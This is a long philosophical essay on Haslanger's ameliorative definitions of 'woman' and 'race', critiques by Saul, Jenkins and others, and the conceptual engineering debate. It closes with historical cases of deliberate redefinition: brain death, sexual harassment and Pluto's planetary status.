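Her political objection is that Haslanger's definition makes "unsubordinated woman" a contradiction, even though feminists have uses for the phrase. A campaigner may want to tell girls about women who escaped subordination, or to describe a future in which every woman has done so. Under the definition, the campaigner would have to say "female" instead, and her audience might wonder why she was avoiding the usual word.

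Mills raised a related worry about race. Some societies may have sorted people into races without ranking them, and historians should look at the evidence to find out. Haslanger agreed that a definition can't settle the historical question. She replied that stipulated definitions help us focus on one kind of thing for a particular purpose, and that some purposes may call for a definition that doesn't include subordination.

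She made a similar concession to Saul's objection. She wrote that it is an open question whether feminists are better off building subordination into the meaning of "woman". She favoured doing so because she expected it to make present injustice vivid, but added, "I don't have the empirical research to support this." This matters because her case for using the old word relies heavily on how listeners will respond. Researchers could test her prediction, for example by describing the same pay gap to two groups of readers, using her definition with only one group, and comparing how many in each want something done about it.

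### Meaning as improvisation

In *Language, Politics and "The Folk"*, a draft of a paper she published the following year, Haslanger (2009) conceded that her earlier discussions had been confusing and that much of what Saul said was right. She remained an externalist, but no longer described meaning mainly as something fixed by samples and discovered by experts. Drawing on work by Laura Schroeter and John Bigelow, she compared meaning to jazz. On this account, speakers interpret what they and others have done with a word so far, learn more about the world, and adjust to one another.

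Haslanger's best example is marriage. If the meaning of "marriage" had always included the rule that it joins a man and a woman, people who supported same-sex marriage would have been talking about something else. She does not find this credible, because the two sides had a social and political disagreement about a single institution. On the improvisational view, they could share the word while disputing something nearly everyone had once believed about marriage.

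In her 2013 reply, Haslanger uses two more examples to explain when people should keep a word after discovering that they were wrong about what it describes. People once believed that monarchs ruled by divine right. When they came to think that a monarch's power rested on custom, they kept the word because it still picked out a group that mattered to anyone interested in government. People also once believed that witches had supernatural powers. When they gave up that belief, nothing important was left to unite the people they had called witches, so they concluded that there were no witches. Haslanger thinks races are like monarchs. The people whom Americans call Black are not a biological kind, but they remain a group of great social and legal significance.

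This version allows different definitions in different settings. A biology laboratory might legitimately use "race" for populations with shared ancestry. Haslanger argues only that the social meaning has a good claim to be the main one in public discussion, where justice is a widely shared goal, and she says even this is open to negotiation.

### Discovery or decision?

If social theory could discover what "race" refers to, as chemistry discovered what "water" refers to, Haslanger might seem to no longer need her political argument. A segregationist and an antiracist would have to accept the same account of race, just as they have to accept the same chemical formula for water. That would help Haslanger persuade people who don't share her aims. But it would not show that those aims can be a reason to define a word one way rather than another, since the facts would have settled the definition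 without them.

In practice, the facts alone do not settle the definition, because someone has to decide which cases are typical and which of their common features to investigate. In the example of the monarchs, someone also has to judge which groups still matter. Political aims can guide these decisions. Mills feared that they might have too much influence. He saw nothing wrong with looking for the truth about race out of a commitment to justice, but he objected to ignoring evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's politics. Haslanger answered that there are many truths to state, and that she chooses among them on political grounds because she wants to change the world as well as describe it.

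This repeats the first step of her 2000 argument. It answers Mills well, but it doesn't support her further claim that hierarchy is what we have been tracking all along. Suppose two groupings of people are equally real and one is more useful to antiracists. Its usefulness is a reason to talk about it now, but not evidence that people in 1950 were referring to it. Externalism therefore helps the political argument by allowing a definition to be correct even if most speakers would reject it. Choosing between definitions still requires political reasons, and the claim about what the words already meant requires evidence of how people used them.

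Haslanger came to rely less on claims about the meanings of words. She said in 2013 that she had mainly wanted to know what race and gender are, and that her talk of manifest, operative and target concepts had obscured this. In *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race* (2019), she denies that there is one right way to ask what race is. She is sympathetic to the philosopher Ron Mallon's proposal to stop arguing about what "race" refers to and ask how we ought to talk, weighing, for example, the value of racial identities against the part that talk of race plays in racism. But she finds this too narrow, because race also shapes where people live and how doctors and courts treat them.

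She cites Saul (2012), in *Politically Significant Terms and Philosophy of Language*, for a parallel argument about "woman". Saul complains that philosophers of language think a lot about "water" and "arthritis" but very little about words such as "woman" and "race". The complaint is fair for this debate, which has relied heavily on a comparison with water.

### Jenkins and the people left out

Katharine Jenkins was more concerned with whether Haslanger's definition served feminism than with whether it matched ordinary usage. In *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016), Jenkins agrees that feminists should choose the concept of a woman that best helps them to fight injustice, but argues that Haslanger chose the wrong one because Haslanger's definition excludes many trans women. Jenkins assumes, without defending the claim in the paper, that trans women are women.

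Haslanger's definition concerns bodily features that other people see or imagine. Jenkins therefore describes four situations in which a trans woman might find herself:

- She has not made her identity public, and people take her for a man.
- She presents herself as a woman, but people see her as a man pretending to be one.
- People accept her as a woman because they believe that she has female bodily features. They may or may not know that she is trans.
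- People accept her as a woman because that is how she wishes them to treat her, whatever they believe about her body. Jenkins says that this is very common in trans communities.

Haslanger's definition covers a woman only if, regularly and for the most part, people believe she has female bodily features and their belief contributes to some disadvantage for her. She may therefore fall outside it if she spends much of her life among people who see her differently. Whether she is covered can also depend on money, because hormones, surgery and some kinds of clothing affect how others see a person, and not everyone can afford them.

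Haslanger accepted that her definition of women left out females who are not oppressed, because a theory of oppression was not meant for them. Jenkins points out that this reason does not apply to trans women, who face discrimination in work, housing and medical care and a high risk of violence. Haslanger herself aimed to take women's agency seriously, and for Jenkins that includes respecting what trans women say about their gender.

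Jenkins considers a defence on Haslanger's behalf, that describing an oppressive system does not mean endorsing it. On this view, if "woman" names a subordinate position, it is hardly an insult to say that someone does not occupy it, and a critic can add that the system's refusal to recognise trans women is one of the things wrong with it. Haslanger also allows that "gender" has other senses, including a psychological one. Jenkins replies that Haslanger treats the social position as the central sense, so many trans women would be women only in a secondary sense, even though the theory is supposed to help a movement organise.

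Jenkins concludes that no definition based on subordination can include every trans woman, because people can subordinate someone for a feature only if they perceive or imagine it. Suppose we defined a woman as someone whom people subordinate because they see her as having a female gender identity. This would still leave out a trans woman who keeps her identity private.

### Gender as class and gender as identity

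Her solution is two target concepts of equal importance. The first is a shortened version of Haslanger's. Someone is *classed as a woman* if her society marks her out for subordination because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

The second concept is *having a female gender identity*. Jenkins adapts it from Haslanger's account of her own racial identity as the White mother of adopted Black children. Haslanger did not think she had become Black, but she had learned to notice norms and dangers that affected her children, and she felt her identity was no longer straightforwardly White. She compared an identity to an internal map. In Jenkins's version, a person has a female gender identity if her map is the kind that would help someone society classes as a woman find her way through the social and material circumstances such people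 typically face.

A person can have such a map without obeying the norms on it. Jenkins compares two women, one who finds hair on her own legs unacceptable and one who is happy to leave it there. The second woman still knows she is breaking a norm for people like her. Both women have a female gender identity, because both take the norm to apply to them. A man with equally hairy legs breaks no norm and has no such experience.

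The two concepts explain different kinds of harm. An employer who won't hire women of a certain age in case they become pregnant harms people who are classed as women, however they think of themselves. Low expectations a woman has absorbed about her abilities may stop her from applying for a promotion, even if nobody at work discriminates against her. The pair also works better than Haslanger's definition for the ship's carpenter of 1890 who passes as a man. Nobody classes her as a woman while the disguise holds, but if she thinks of herself as a woman evading the rules for women, she has a female gender identity.

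Jenkins then takes up the separate question of what the word "woman" should refer to. She would use it for people with a female gender identity, and a phrase such as "classed as a woman" for the social position. She fears that using "woman" for the social position, even as one of two senses, would add to the exclusion of trans women from feminism, where other women have more power. Haslanger had hoped that people would stop identifying as women. Jenkins observes that being invited to do so means something different to a person who has had to struggle for recognition as a woman, and that someone can also resist subordination by living as a woman on her own terms.

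These reasons depend on present circumstances. Jenkins thinks that if everyone respected trans people's identities, feminists could safely use "women" for the social position when that was plainly the topic, though she would still want both concepts.

Jenkins's definition of gender identity may not include everyone she wants it to. She says it entails that all trans women have a female gender identity. Yet she also imagines someone who thinks of herself as a woman but whose only idea of femininity is that she must wear green socks. Jenkins denies that this person has a female gender identity, because she has no contact with any norm that a real society applies to women. Thinking of oneself as a woman is therefore not enough. Every trans woman may in fact have enough contact with real norms, but the definition does not entail that they do.

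A harder case is a woman with a severe cognitive disability who does not understand such norms. People may class her as a woman and mistreat her for it. Jenkins's first concept covers her, but if we reserve the word "woman" for the second, we may have to stop calling her a woman.

Philosophers have not settled how gender identity relates to gender as a social position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Feminist Metaphysics* lists several later works on the subject, including two by Jenkins. Other writers reject the project. *Not the Social Kind* argues that philosophers were wrong to agree that "woman" must name a social kind, and to accept that the concept could be at fault for not being inclusive enough. Alex Byrne has argued that women are adult human females and that "woman" names only a biological category. Dembroff (2021) replied that Byrne's argument was unclear and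 inconsistent. Jenkins's paper gives critics like Byrne little reason to change their minds, because it begins from a premise they would not accept.

### When purposes conflict

Jenkins concludes from Haslanger's method that groups with different aims can inquire into the same concept and reach different results. Haslanger had put "our" in quotation marks when she wrote about "our" purposes, to show that people might contest whose purposes those were. Jenkins adds that an inquiry can be no better than its goals, and that the goals depend on whom the inquirers have in mind. White, middle-class feminists who are not trans may consult only their own needs and so exclude other women's needs before the inquiry has properly begun. Jenkins proposes counting trans women among the feminists whose aims guide the inquiry.

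Different aims need not conflict. Jenkins helped organise a Reclaim the Night march, a protest against violence towards women, and the committee wanted only women to take part. All its members agreed that this included trans women. They also wanted to welcome people who did not identify as women but were in danger because others took them for women, such as some trans men. They considered inviting everyone affected by violence against women, but that would have included men whose relatives had suffered it. They settled on inviting all "self-defining women" and anyone who experienced discrimination because people perceived them as female. The whole committee accepted this wording immediately.

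They could do so because they already agreed about who the march was for. On a divided committee, some members might want a march for females only, because they see the protest as being about what men do to female bodies, while others might refuse to join any march that excludes trans women. Both groups might call their aims feminist. Jenkins's two concepts would help them say exactly what they disagree about, but the march can have only one rule about who may join.

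Consulting more people would not help either. If both groups count among the "we" whose purposes matter, the purposes conflict. If only one counts, someone has to justify leaving the other out, and Jenkins's justification would rest on the claim that trans women are women, which the other group may deny. Haslanger requires that purposes be legitimate, so the groups would have to argue about what feminism owes to whom, and about matters of fact, such as whether either policy would put anyone at risk. Ameliorative inquiry can use the results of that argument but cannot replace it.

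Without agreement, the more powerful group may get its way. Haslanger remarks that speakers settle a word's meaning sometimes by negotiation and sometimes by power, according to "who holds the means of (linguistic) production". Jenkins, who argues for using the word "woman" for gender identity, proposes that in such situations speakers should avoid uses of a word that further marginalise people who already have less say. But this principle works only if the parties can agree on who has less say. Each group on the imagined committee might claim to be the one that nobody listens to.

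## Can meanings be changed without changing the subject? The debate from 2013

In 2013 the philosophers Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett proposed a general study of choices like the one Jenkins's committee faced over one word for a march. In a pair of papers, they called the question of which concepts we should use, and why, "conceptual ethics". They used "ethics" broadly, to cover a chemist's reasons for preferring one concept of an acid as well as a feminist's reasons for preferring one concept of a woman.

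Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018) did much to shape the later debate. He treats trying to get people to adopt an improved concept as part of conceptual engineering. In *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett hold that concepts can have moral and political defects, as well as defects that hinder clear reasoning or good theory. Haslanger's method thus became one example of a general programme. Other examples were astronomers' redefinition of "planet" in 2006 and Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that a forgetful man's beliefs can include what he has written in his notebook, because a concept of belief that allows this is more useful for explaining what people do.

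### The master argument

Cappelen (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering*, gives what he calls the master argument for the programme. It has five steps:

1. Any word that has a meaning could have had many similar meanings instead.
2. We have no good reason to think that the meaning it ended up with is the best of these, and there will usually be many better ones.
3. When we speak, think and theorise, it is important that our words have meanings as good as possible.
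4. So philosophers should look for good meanings for their central terms, and these will usually not be the meanings the terms already have.
5. So whatever philosophers are studying, they should assess and improve the meanings of their central terms.

Cappelen thinks the same is true of every other kind of inquiry. To support the first step, he points out that philosophers have proposed hundreds of definitions of "knows" that differ only over a few strange cases. The word presumably has one of these meanings and could easily have had another. To support the second, he argues that nobody designed our language. Its meanings came from a messy process that served the purposes of people long dead, and it would be amazing if they were ideal for ours. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had defended ordinary language by saying that a distinction must have some merit if it has worked well in daily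 life. Cappelen agrees, but replies that such a distinction can still be improved, as Austin himself accepted.

The third step is the most doubtful. A stable meaning is valuable because it lets people read old laws and understand their grandparents, and a slightly better meaning may not justify the confusion of changing it. Plunkett suggested to Cappelen that good enough meanings might suffice, and Cappelen is open to this. The argument would then support examining our concepts everywhere but changing them only sometimes. The argument also leaves open what makes one meaning better than another. Cappelen counts non-theoretical advantages, so Haslanger's political aims are admissible, but the five steps don't give them priority over anybody else's.

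### An old question and a new answer

Strawson's complaint that Carnap was changing the subject applies to the whole programme. *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)* (Ball 2020) quotes a version of it from the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. People have long wondered whether anyone acts freely if earlier events determine everything we do. Suppose a philosopher announces that by a "free action" he means one that the agent would not have done if she had chosen otherwise. Many actions plainly fit this definition, and they are compatible with determinism. Jackson objects that this turns an interesting debate into "easy exercises in deductions from stipulative definitions". The announcement should not reassure anyone who was already worried about freedom.

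Haslanger's definition of "woman" invites the same objection. Suppose that in 1990 a sociologist asks, "Are all women oppressed?" By "women" she means adult females, and she answers no because she is thinking of a rich widow who runs her own company and has never, as far as anyone can tell, been worse off for being female. Ten years later a colleague adopts Haslanger's definition, on which every woman is subordinate in at least one respect, and answers yes without studying anybody. If the widow really suffers no disadvantage, the colleague's definition implies that she isn't a woman.

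If Strawson is right, the two sociologists only seem to contradict each other, because they have used the same sentence to ask different questions and the colleague has answered the easier one.

### Keeping the concept's function

In her 2000 paper, Haslanger required only that a revised term keep its central functions. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019), she explains how a concept could survive a change in what it applies to. She treats a concept's content as a way of dividing everything possible into what fits and what doesn't, and having the concept as a set of abilities for responding to that division. A vet and a dog owner divide the world into dogs and other things in the same way, though the vet can answer many more questions about dogs.

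We can therefore improve a concept in two ways. In *epistemic* amelioration, we learn more about what the concept already includes and excludes, as when researchers find that poverty takes different forms at different ages. In *semantic* amelioration, we change what it includes. Strawson's objection does not apply to epistemic amelioration. If Haslanger's account of women is an epistemic improvement, the word has always referred to a subordinate group, and the sociologist was mistaken when she said no.

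Moving a concept's boundary is harder to defend, because a critic can say that the result is a different concept. Haslanger answers with the example of the metre. Since 1798 scientists have fixed its length at least six times, using different standards, and some of the changes altered the length very slightly. It is natural to say that they were improving one unit rather than replacing it with a series of others, because they used it for the same purpose throughout.

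Most words have no designer whose purpose we can look up, so Haslanger identifies a concept's function by its role in a system. Bees, for example, are pollinators in the production of corn and producers in the production of honey. Marriage, in the societies she discusses, regulated sexual intimacy, provided for the care of children and created households that worked as economic units. Same-sex couples lived as married couples, and their communities treated them as married, before any law recognised them. She argues that marriage remained the same concept when it widened to include them, because it gave the new set of couples the same place in the social system as the old set.

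On this reply, whether the two sociologists are discussing the same subject depends on what the first one was trying to do. If she wanted to understand why one group does most of the childcare and earns less, the concept's role was to identify the people society puts in that position. Her colleague's definition keeps that role, so they are asking the same question. If she was planning a cancer screening programme, the concept had a different role, and her colleague has changed the subject. Haslanger accepts that the system we attend to depends on what we want to explain, and she offers no rule for deciding when a concept has survived a change in definition.

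The metre also shows a limit of the reply. Scientists could have made the metre twice as long, and it would have been just as good a uniform standard. But someone who had ordered three metres of cloth the day before would have received twice as much as they wanted. A concept can keep its function while the answers to people's old questions change completely. So even if the colleague's "yes" is about women, the first sociologist still needs to know that the criteria for who counts as a woman have changed.

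### Keeping the topic

Cappelen argues that people can talk about the same topic even if their words differ somewhat in meaning. Suppose a teacher says that Jill is smart, comparing her with her classmates, and an employer says that Jill is smart, comparing her with other applicants. Their claims are true under slightly different conditions, but we can still truly report that both said that Jill is smart. He thinks the same applies to definitions, so people at the start and end of a century can both be talking about families even if the meaning of "family" has changed in between.

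On this view, the two sociologists are both talking about whether all women are oppressed, although they disagree about who counts as a woman. A historian could report that one denied it and the other asserted it. Keeping the word "woman" helps the historian notice that their claims are connected. Cappelen observes that millions of strangers share a single conversation about terrorism largely because they all use the word "terrorism", and that someone who joined using a newly invented word would probably fail to connect with the others.

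Cappelen treats the idea of a topic as basic and doesn't explain it further, which makes it hard to say when a revision has gone too far. According to Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, the philosopher Sarah Sawyer argues that he cannot explain how a topic stays the same while a word's extension changes a great deal, as when "fish" stopped applying to whales. She thinks something must connect the word to the topic independently of its extension, and that concepts do this, but Cappelen's theory avoids concepts.

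Sharing a topic is also not enough to answer Strawson. A gymnastics coach says that Maria is tall, and a basketball scout says that she isn't. Both are talking about Maria's height, and we could report that one called her tall and the other denied it. But if the coach wants to know whether Maria is too tall for the uneven bars, the scout's opinion doesn't help. In the same way, the colleague's "yes" may be on the first sociologist's topic without answering her question.

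### Meaning the same thing all along

Ball rejects the assumption, shared by Haslanger's critics and many of her defenders, that a revisionary definition gives a word a new meaning. His evidence is how people argue. Suppose an opponent of same-sex marriage says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If she and her opponents mean different things by "marriage", this remark should not help her case. It may be true in her sense of the word, but then it is irrelevant to whether the word should also cover same-sex couples, and in her opponents' sense it is obviously false. Yet her opponents feel that the remark puts pressure on their view, and they answer it, for instance by pointing out that couples too old to have children can marry. Their response makes sense if everyone is arguing about the same thing.

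Ball needs to explain how a definition that departs from what people believe can still state what they mean. He starts with names. When parents name a baby Ansel, they fix what the name refers to, and people who have never heard of the naming can still use it correctly. What a speaker means can therefore depend on a decision she knows nothing about. Ball adds that the decision can come after the use. If speakers eventually accept a definition on reasonable grounds, their acceptance helps fix what the word meant throughout the discussion. Someone who changes her mind about same-sex marriage usually says that she was wrong before, and on Ball's view she can be right about that.

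On Ball's view, the subject stays the same whether people reasonably accept Haslanger's definition or reasonably reject it. If nearly everyone accepts it after decades of argument, then all women were oppressed in 1990, the sociologist's "no" was false when she said it, and the widow had never been a woman. If people reject it instead, the colleague was wrong about what women are.

On Ball's account, what the sociologist meant in 1990 depends on how people argue after her death, which is strange. Ball thinks the alternative is worse, because it would privilege the views people held before they had looked at the evidence. He also allows that an argument can end with both sides agreeing that they have been talking past each other, and that their agreement helps to make this true. His account is less clear about disputes that never end, and Gallie expected disputes about democracy to be of this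 kind.

Combining this reply with Haslanger's argument of 2000 raises a further difficulty. Ball holds that there are no special questions about which concepts to use, only ordinary questions about which claims to accept. But the fact that accepting a claim would help feminism is not normally a reason to think that the claim is true. Haslanger could reply that her aims help to determine which of several acceptable definitions speakers settle on. Even so, Ball's view treats her definition as a claim about women. This protects her from the charge of changing the subject, but it means that she needs reasons to think the definition is true, which she would not need if she were only stipulating a meaning.

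The sociologists have a simpler option, which is to ask how many adult females are disadvantaged because of their sex, and separately whether those who are should be called women. Strawson's objection then has little force, because nobody is presenting an answer to one question as an answer to the other. The objection applies again when the colleague publishes her result under the headline "All women are oppressed" and gives the definition only in a footnote.

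### Do concepts do anything except refer?

Louise Antony, in *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, thinks politics comes in when we assert something, and that the whole discussion has wrongly looked for it in our concepts. She follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in treating concepts as the words of an inner language that we think in. Infants have concepts before they can speak, and so do some animals. In one experiment, for example, rooks worked out that dropping stones into a tube of water would bring a floating grub within reach. On her view, a concept's only purpose is to pick something out so that we can think about it. So people can assert or deny that trans women should be free to use the ladies' toilets, whether their concept of a woman is biological or social.

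She also argues that revision is impossible. To revise my concept of a woman, I would have to intend it to refer to something else. I would need the old concept to form that intention, and while I was using it, it would keep its old reference. I can build new concepts by combining those I have, but this leaves the old one unchanged.

Part of this may be right without much harm to Haslanger's project. Imagine a factory whose accident form has one box for operator error and another for machine fault. Neither box implies anything about working hours, but a manager who reads the totals won't learn how many accidents happen in the tenth hour of a shift, because nobody has counted them. The trade union has a political reason to want a third box, for long shifts. Antony is right that even with the box, the union must still *say* that long shifts are dangerous. But the union needs the category to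 find out whether the claim is true. Political aims can therefore be a reason to have one concept rather than another, even if concepts only refer.

*Politics, Words, and Concepts* is compatible with this, since Antony allows us to add new concepts. She would say that Haslanger added one and then moved the word "woman" to it. People would still disagree about whether that move was wise.

Haslanger has a bolder reply to a similar claim in Cappelen's *Fixing Language*. Cappelen says that "salmon" is useful because it lets us talk about salmon, and "freedom" because it lets us talk about freedom. Beyond that, he says, people use the words for so many purposes that none of them is *the* function. The philosopher Amie Thomasson answers that this treats every use of a thing as its function, as though a screwdriver became a doorstop whenever someone propped a door open with it. Haslanger adds that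 social concepts can help create the things they refer to. Salmon would swim upriver whatever we called them, but two men could not legally marry until the law's concept of marriage allowed it, so it is fair to judge such a concept partly by what it makes possible.

### If nobody can control what words mean

Even if a better definition would not change the subject, someone still has to get the word to mean it. Haslanger relied on semantic externalism to argue that ordinary speakers could be wrong about what "woman" means. Cappelen, who is also an externalist, thinks that the same theory makes it very hard to change a meaning on purpose. If externalists are right, what a word means today depends partly on how people introduced it, often long ago and with no record. It also depends on how speakers passed it on, and its reference sometimes shifted along the way. Some externalists add that meaning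 depends on the whole pattern of a community's use, in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. We can't change how people introduced a word or passed it on in the past, and no one controls how everyone else uses it now.

Burgess and Plunkett suggested in 2013 that changing meanings looks easier for an internalist, who thinks that what I mean depends only on facts about me. Cappelen doubts even this. Meanings could depend on what is in my head without being what I want them to be, just as my blood pressure depends on my body but I can't lower it just by deciding to.

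He thinks people may as well go on discussing what words should mean, but "without illusions". He compares this with talking about crime in Baltimore or poverty in Bangladesh, which hardly ever has much effect on either. He couldn't even get his way about speed bumps in his own street. People still discuss such things because they care how the world should be.

This comparison helps defend the judgement that a word has the wrong meaning, but it gives less support to a political argument for changing that meaning. The benefits Haslanger hoped to gain by redefining "woman" depend on people adopting the new definition. If nobody can bring that about, trying to do so won't produce those benefits and may still cause misunderstandings. Haslanger would then have a reason to wish that the word meant something else, but not yet a reason to campaign for the change.

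A definition that a writer adopts for her own work is a different case. Koch and colleagues describe Mark Pinder's example of a football pundit who says he will use "statisticians" to mean people who never play but know every result and rule. The pundit then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians do. His listeners understand him at once, without a theory of how words get their meanings. Pinder reads Haslanger's project as a definition of this kind, for use within a theory. That reading fits her willingness to use other words, but not her hope of changing how people see themselves. Legislatures can similarly define the terms in their own statutes.

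Steffen Koch thinks Cappelen has underestimated how much groups can change the language as a whole. According to versions of externalism that explain how reference changes, a community can change a word's meaning by using it "wrongly" for long enough. No individual controls the process, but a movement might influence it. Haslanger holds a similar view. She admits that articles in philosophy journals don't change what ordinary words mean, but she thinks social movements and changes in the law sometimes do, and that philosophers can work with them.

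Jennifer Nado questions whether campaigners need a change in meaning. In her thought experiment, which Koch and colleagues quote, a God of Semantics reveals that "marriage" refers only to unions of a man and a woman, and that new usage can never change this. Nado thinks supporters of same-sex marriage would keep trying to persuade people to classify same-sex and opposite-sex couples together. The revelation might matter to a judge who believes she must apply an old statute in its original sense, but it would matter much less to a couple whose neighbours, employer and hospital already treated them as married.

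Guido Löhr and Amie Thomasson put the point in terms of social norms. They argue that someone who revises a concept is trying to change when people are entitled to apply a word and what they may conclude from it. For example, a philosopher who says that a cyberattack can be an act of war wants others to stop correcting her for saying so and to accept what follows, perhaps that the victim may defend itself. Norms are difficult to change, but we know something about how people change them, and we can check whether they have succeeded.

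Cappelen's doubt is therefore less damaging if political aims concern what people do with a word rather than what it means in an externalist's sense. But anyone who defends a definition on political grounds then has to show more than that people would be better off if the word had the new meaning. They also have to give reasons to expect that enough people will start using the word that way, and that they will treat one another differently when they do.

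## What happened when definitions were changed on purpose

Philosophers call getting people to use a revised concept the "implementation challenge". Cappelen doubts that people can control such changes, which suggests that anyone who succeeds has been lucky. Yet people have changed definitions on purpose, and some of the changes have lasted. Doctors changed the test for death, campaigners persuaded American courts to recognise a wrong that had lacked a name, and astronomers voted that Pluto was not a planet.

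### Death, 1968

Doctors and lawyers long agreed that people were dead when their heart and breathing had stopped for good. They seldom had to ask whether someone with a destroyed brain was alive, because such a person stopped breathing and the heart soon stopped too. But by the 1960s, a ventilator could keep such a patient's chest moving and heart beating for days.

In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, was an anaesthetist, and the members included a transplant surgeon, a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. They described bedside tests in which the patient had to show no response even to severe pain, no movement, no breathing without the ventilator, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the result. The doctor also had to rule out extreme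 cold and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least a day later.

The committee's stated reasons were practical. Patients in this condition greatly burdened their families and hospitals, and occupied beds that others needed. The old criteria could also cause controversy when surgeons sought organs for transplant. Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant eight months earlier, and a surgeon who removed a beating heart might be charged with homicide if the donor was still legally alive. The dean of the medical school, Robert Ebert, had objected to the wording of an earlier draft because readers might think the committee wanted to redefine death to obtain organs.

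The committee was prestigious but had no power to change the law. Kansas passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970, and in 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law for every state. Under the model law, a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Nearly every state now accepts this standard or something close to it.

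People still dispute the definition. New Jersey lets families reject it on religious grounds. In 2013 doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator until 2018. California had issued her death certificate, but New Jersey allowed doctors to treat her as a living patient. Some patients who meet every bedside test for brain death still release hormones controlled by the brain, so it is doubtful that *all* functions of the brain have stopped. The commission that drafts model laws for the states tried to revise the wording, but suspended the work in 2023 when its members could not agree.

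The case shows why a useful result isn't enough to justify a definition. Patients in a permanent vegetative state breathe on their own but show no awareness. Calling them dead could also provide organs and free hospital beds, but hardly anyone thinks this would be a good reason to do it. Defenders of the brain criterion therefore usually add a claim about what death is, for example that a body without a working brain is no longer an organism functioning as a whole.

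The committee's aims also didn't strictly require a new definition. Legislators could have kept the old one and allowed doctors to switch off ventilators, or to take organs, before the heart stopped. The bioethicist Robert Truog has argued for dropping the rule that donors of vital organs must be dead. But many other rules depend on the word "dead", including those about homicide, inheritance and burial. Redefining death changed how all these rules applied to these patients, and nobody had to propose publicly that surgeons be allowed to take a living person's heart.

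### Sexual harassment, 1975 to 1986

In 1974, Carmita Wood left her job in a physics laboratory at Cornell University after, by her account, a senior scientist had repeatedly touched her against her will. New York State refused her unemployment benefit because it regarded her reasons for leaving as personal. Wood took her story to Lin Farley and other activists at Cornell, who had heard many like it. They planned a public meeting for May 1975 and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but chose "sexual harassment" because they wanted a term that would also cover subtler behaviour.

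Their aim was political, as Haslanger's was, but they didn't have to make anyone give up an existing word. They and their allies did need to change an existing legal concept. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, and judges at first held that this didn't cover sexual advances. In 1975 a federal court in Arizona dismissed two women's claim on the ground that their supervisor had been satisfying a personal urge rather than following company policy.

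Other courts soon disagreed, starting with one in Washington in 1976. In 1979 the lawyer Catharine MacKinnon published a book arguing that harassment is sex discrimination, because it happens to women as women and helps keep them in inferior jobs. The federal agency that enforces the act adopted guidelines in 1980. They covered bosses who demanded sex in return for a job or promotion, and unwelcome sexual conduct that made a workplace hostile. The Supreme Court accepted both kinds of claim in 1986, when it ruled unanimously that Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee, could sue even if she had suffered no financial loss.

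The activists chose the name, but judges and officials had the power to attach consequences to it. The name also let people count something they had previously known only through separate stories. When a federal board surveyed government employees in 1980, 42 per cent of the women and 15 per cent of the men said they had received unwanted sexual attention at work in the previous two years. Like the trade union's extra box on an accident form, the category did not determine what the survey would find.

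Few people now deny that sexual harassment exists, though they disagree about its limits. Federal courts require the conduct to be "severe or pervasive", while New York dropped that requirement from its own law in 2019. Courts have also applied the concept more broadly than MacKinnon's original argument, which was about the subordination of women. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed a man who worked on an oil rig to sue over harassment by other men.

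### Planet, 2006

Before 2006, astronomers had no official definition of "planet". They had a list of nine planets and a rough idea that a planet was a large body orbiting the Sun. In 2005 a team led by Mike Brown announced the discovery of Eris, which seemed to be slightly larger than Pluto, so it was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

The decision fell to the International Astronomical Union, which is responsible for naming celestial bodies. One of its committees first proposed that any round body orbiting a star should count, provided that it was neither a star itself nor a moon. This would have given the solar system twelve planets at once, with more likely to follow. After days of argument in Prague, the members present rejected the proposal and voted for a definition with three conditions. A planet in our solar system must:

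1. orbit the Sun,
2. have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
3. have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The Union put it in a new category, "dwarf planets", for bodies that meet the first two conditions but not the third and are not moons.

The International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006 for mainly scientific reasons. The eight remaining planets dominate their orbits, which matters to anyone studying how the solar system formed. The Union also had an administrative reason, because it used different procedures for naming planets and smaller bodies. But only about 400 of its roughly 9,000 members voted, and some planetary scientists still reject the result. Alan Stern, who led the mission that sent a spacecraft past Pluto, prefers a definition based on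 roundness. That definition suits geologists, who care more about whether a world has mountains and glaciers than about what else shares its orbit.

These scientists are like the greengrocer and the botanist who use "berry" for different groups of fruit, but they work in neighbouring fields and both want the prestigious word "planet". The International Astronomical Union can decide what its own catalogues include, but it has less influence elsewhere. In 2024, for example, Arizona, where Pluto was discovered, made Pluto its official state planet.

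### The part played by institutions

In each of these cases, the people who wanted a new definition either ran an institution that would use it or persuaded one to adopt it. They didn't have to control how English speakers in general used the word. Cappelen could still say that we don't know whether the meaning of "death" has changed. Relatives of a patient on a ventilator may still say that she is alive, and that matters to them, but the surgeon's legal position depends on the statute.

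The philosopher van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, explains why some concepts are easier to change in this way. A specific concept has a definite function in one practice. Designers of self-driving cars, for example, need a concept of control that helps them reduce risk and decide who is responsible for what a car does. They can judge a proposed definition by how well it serves those two purposes. The generic concept of control has no such short list of functions, because people also speak of democratic control and of a thermostat controlling a room. A committee that redefined it for everyone would disrupt uses it had never considered. It would also have trouble explaining what entitled it to try, a difficulty philosophers call the authority problem.

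On this account, the astronomers had a fairly easy task. The Harvard committee had a harder one, because death matters to families, religions and insurers as well as doctors. The committee changed what hospitals do, and the remaining disputes come largely from people who need the concept for something else. Haslanger's "woman" is at least as general as "death", and no single institution decides how people use it.

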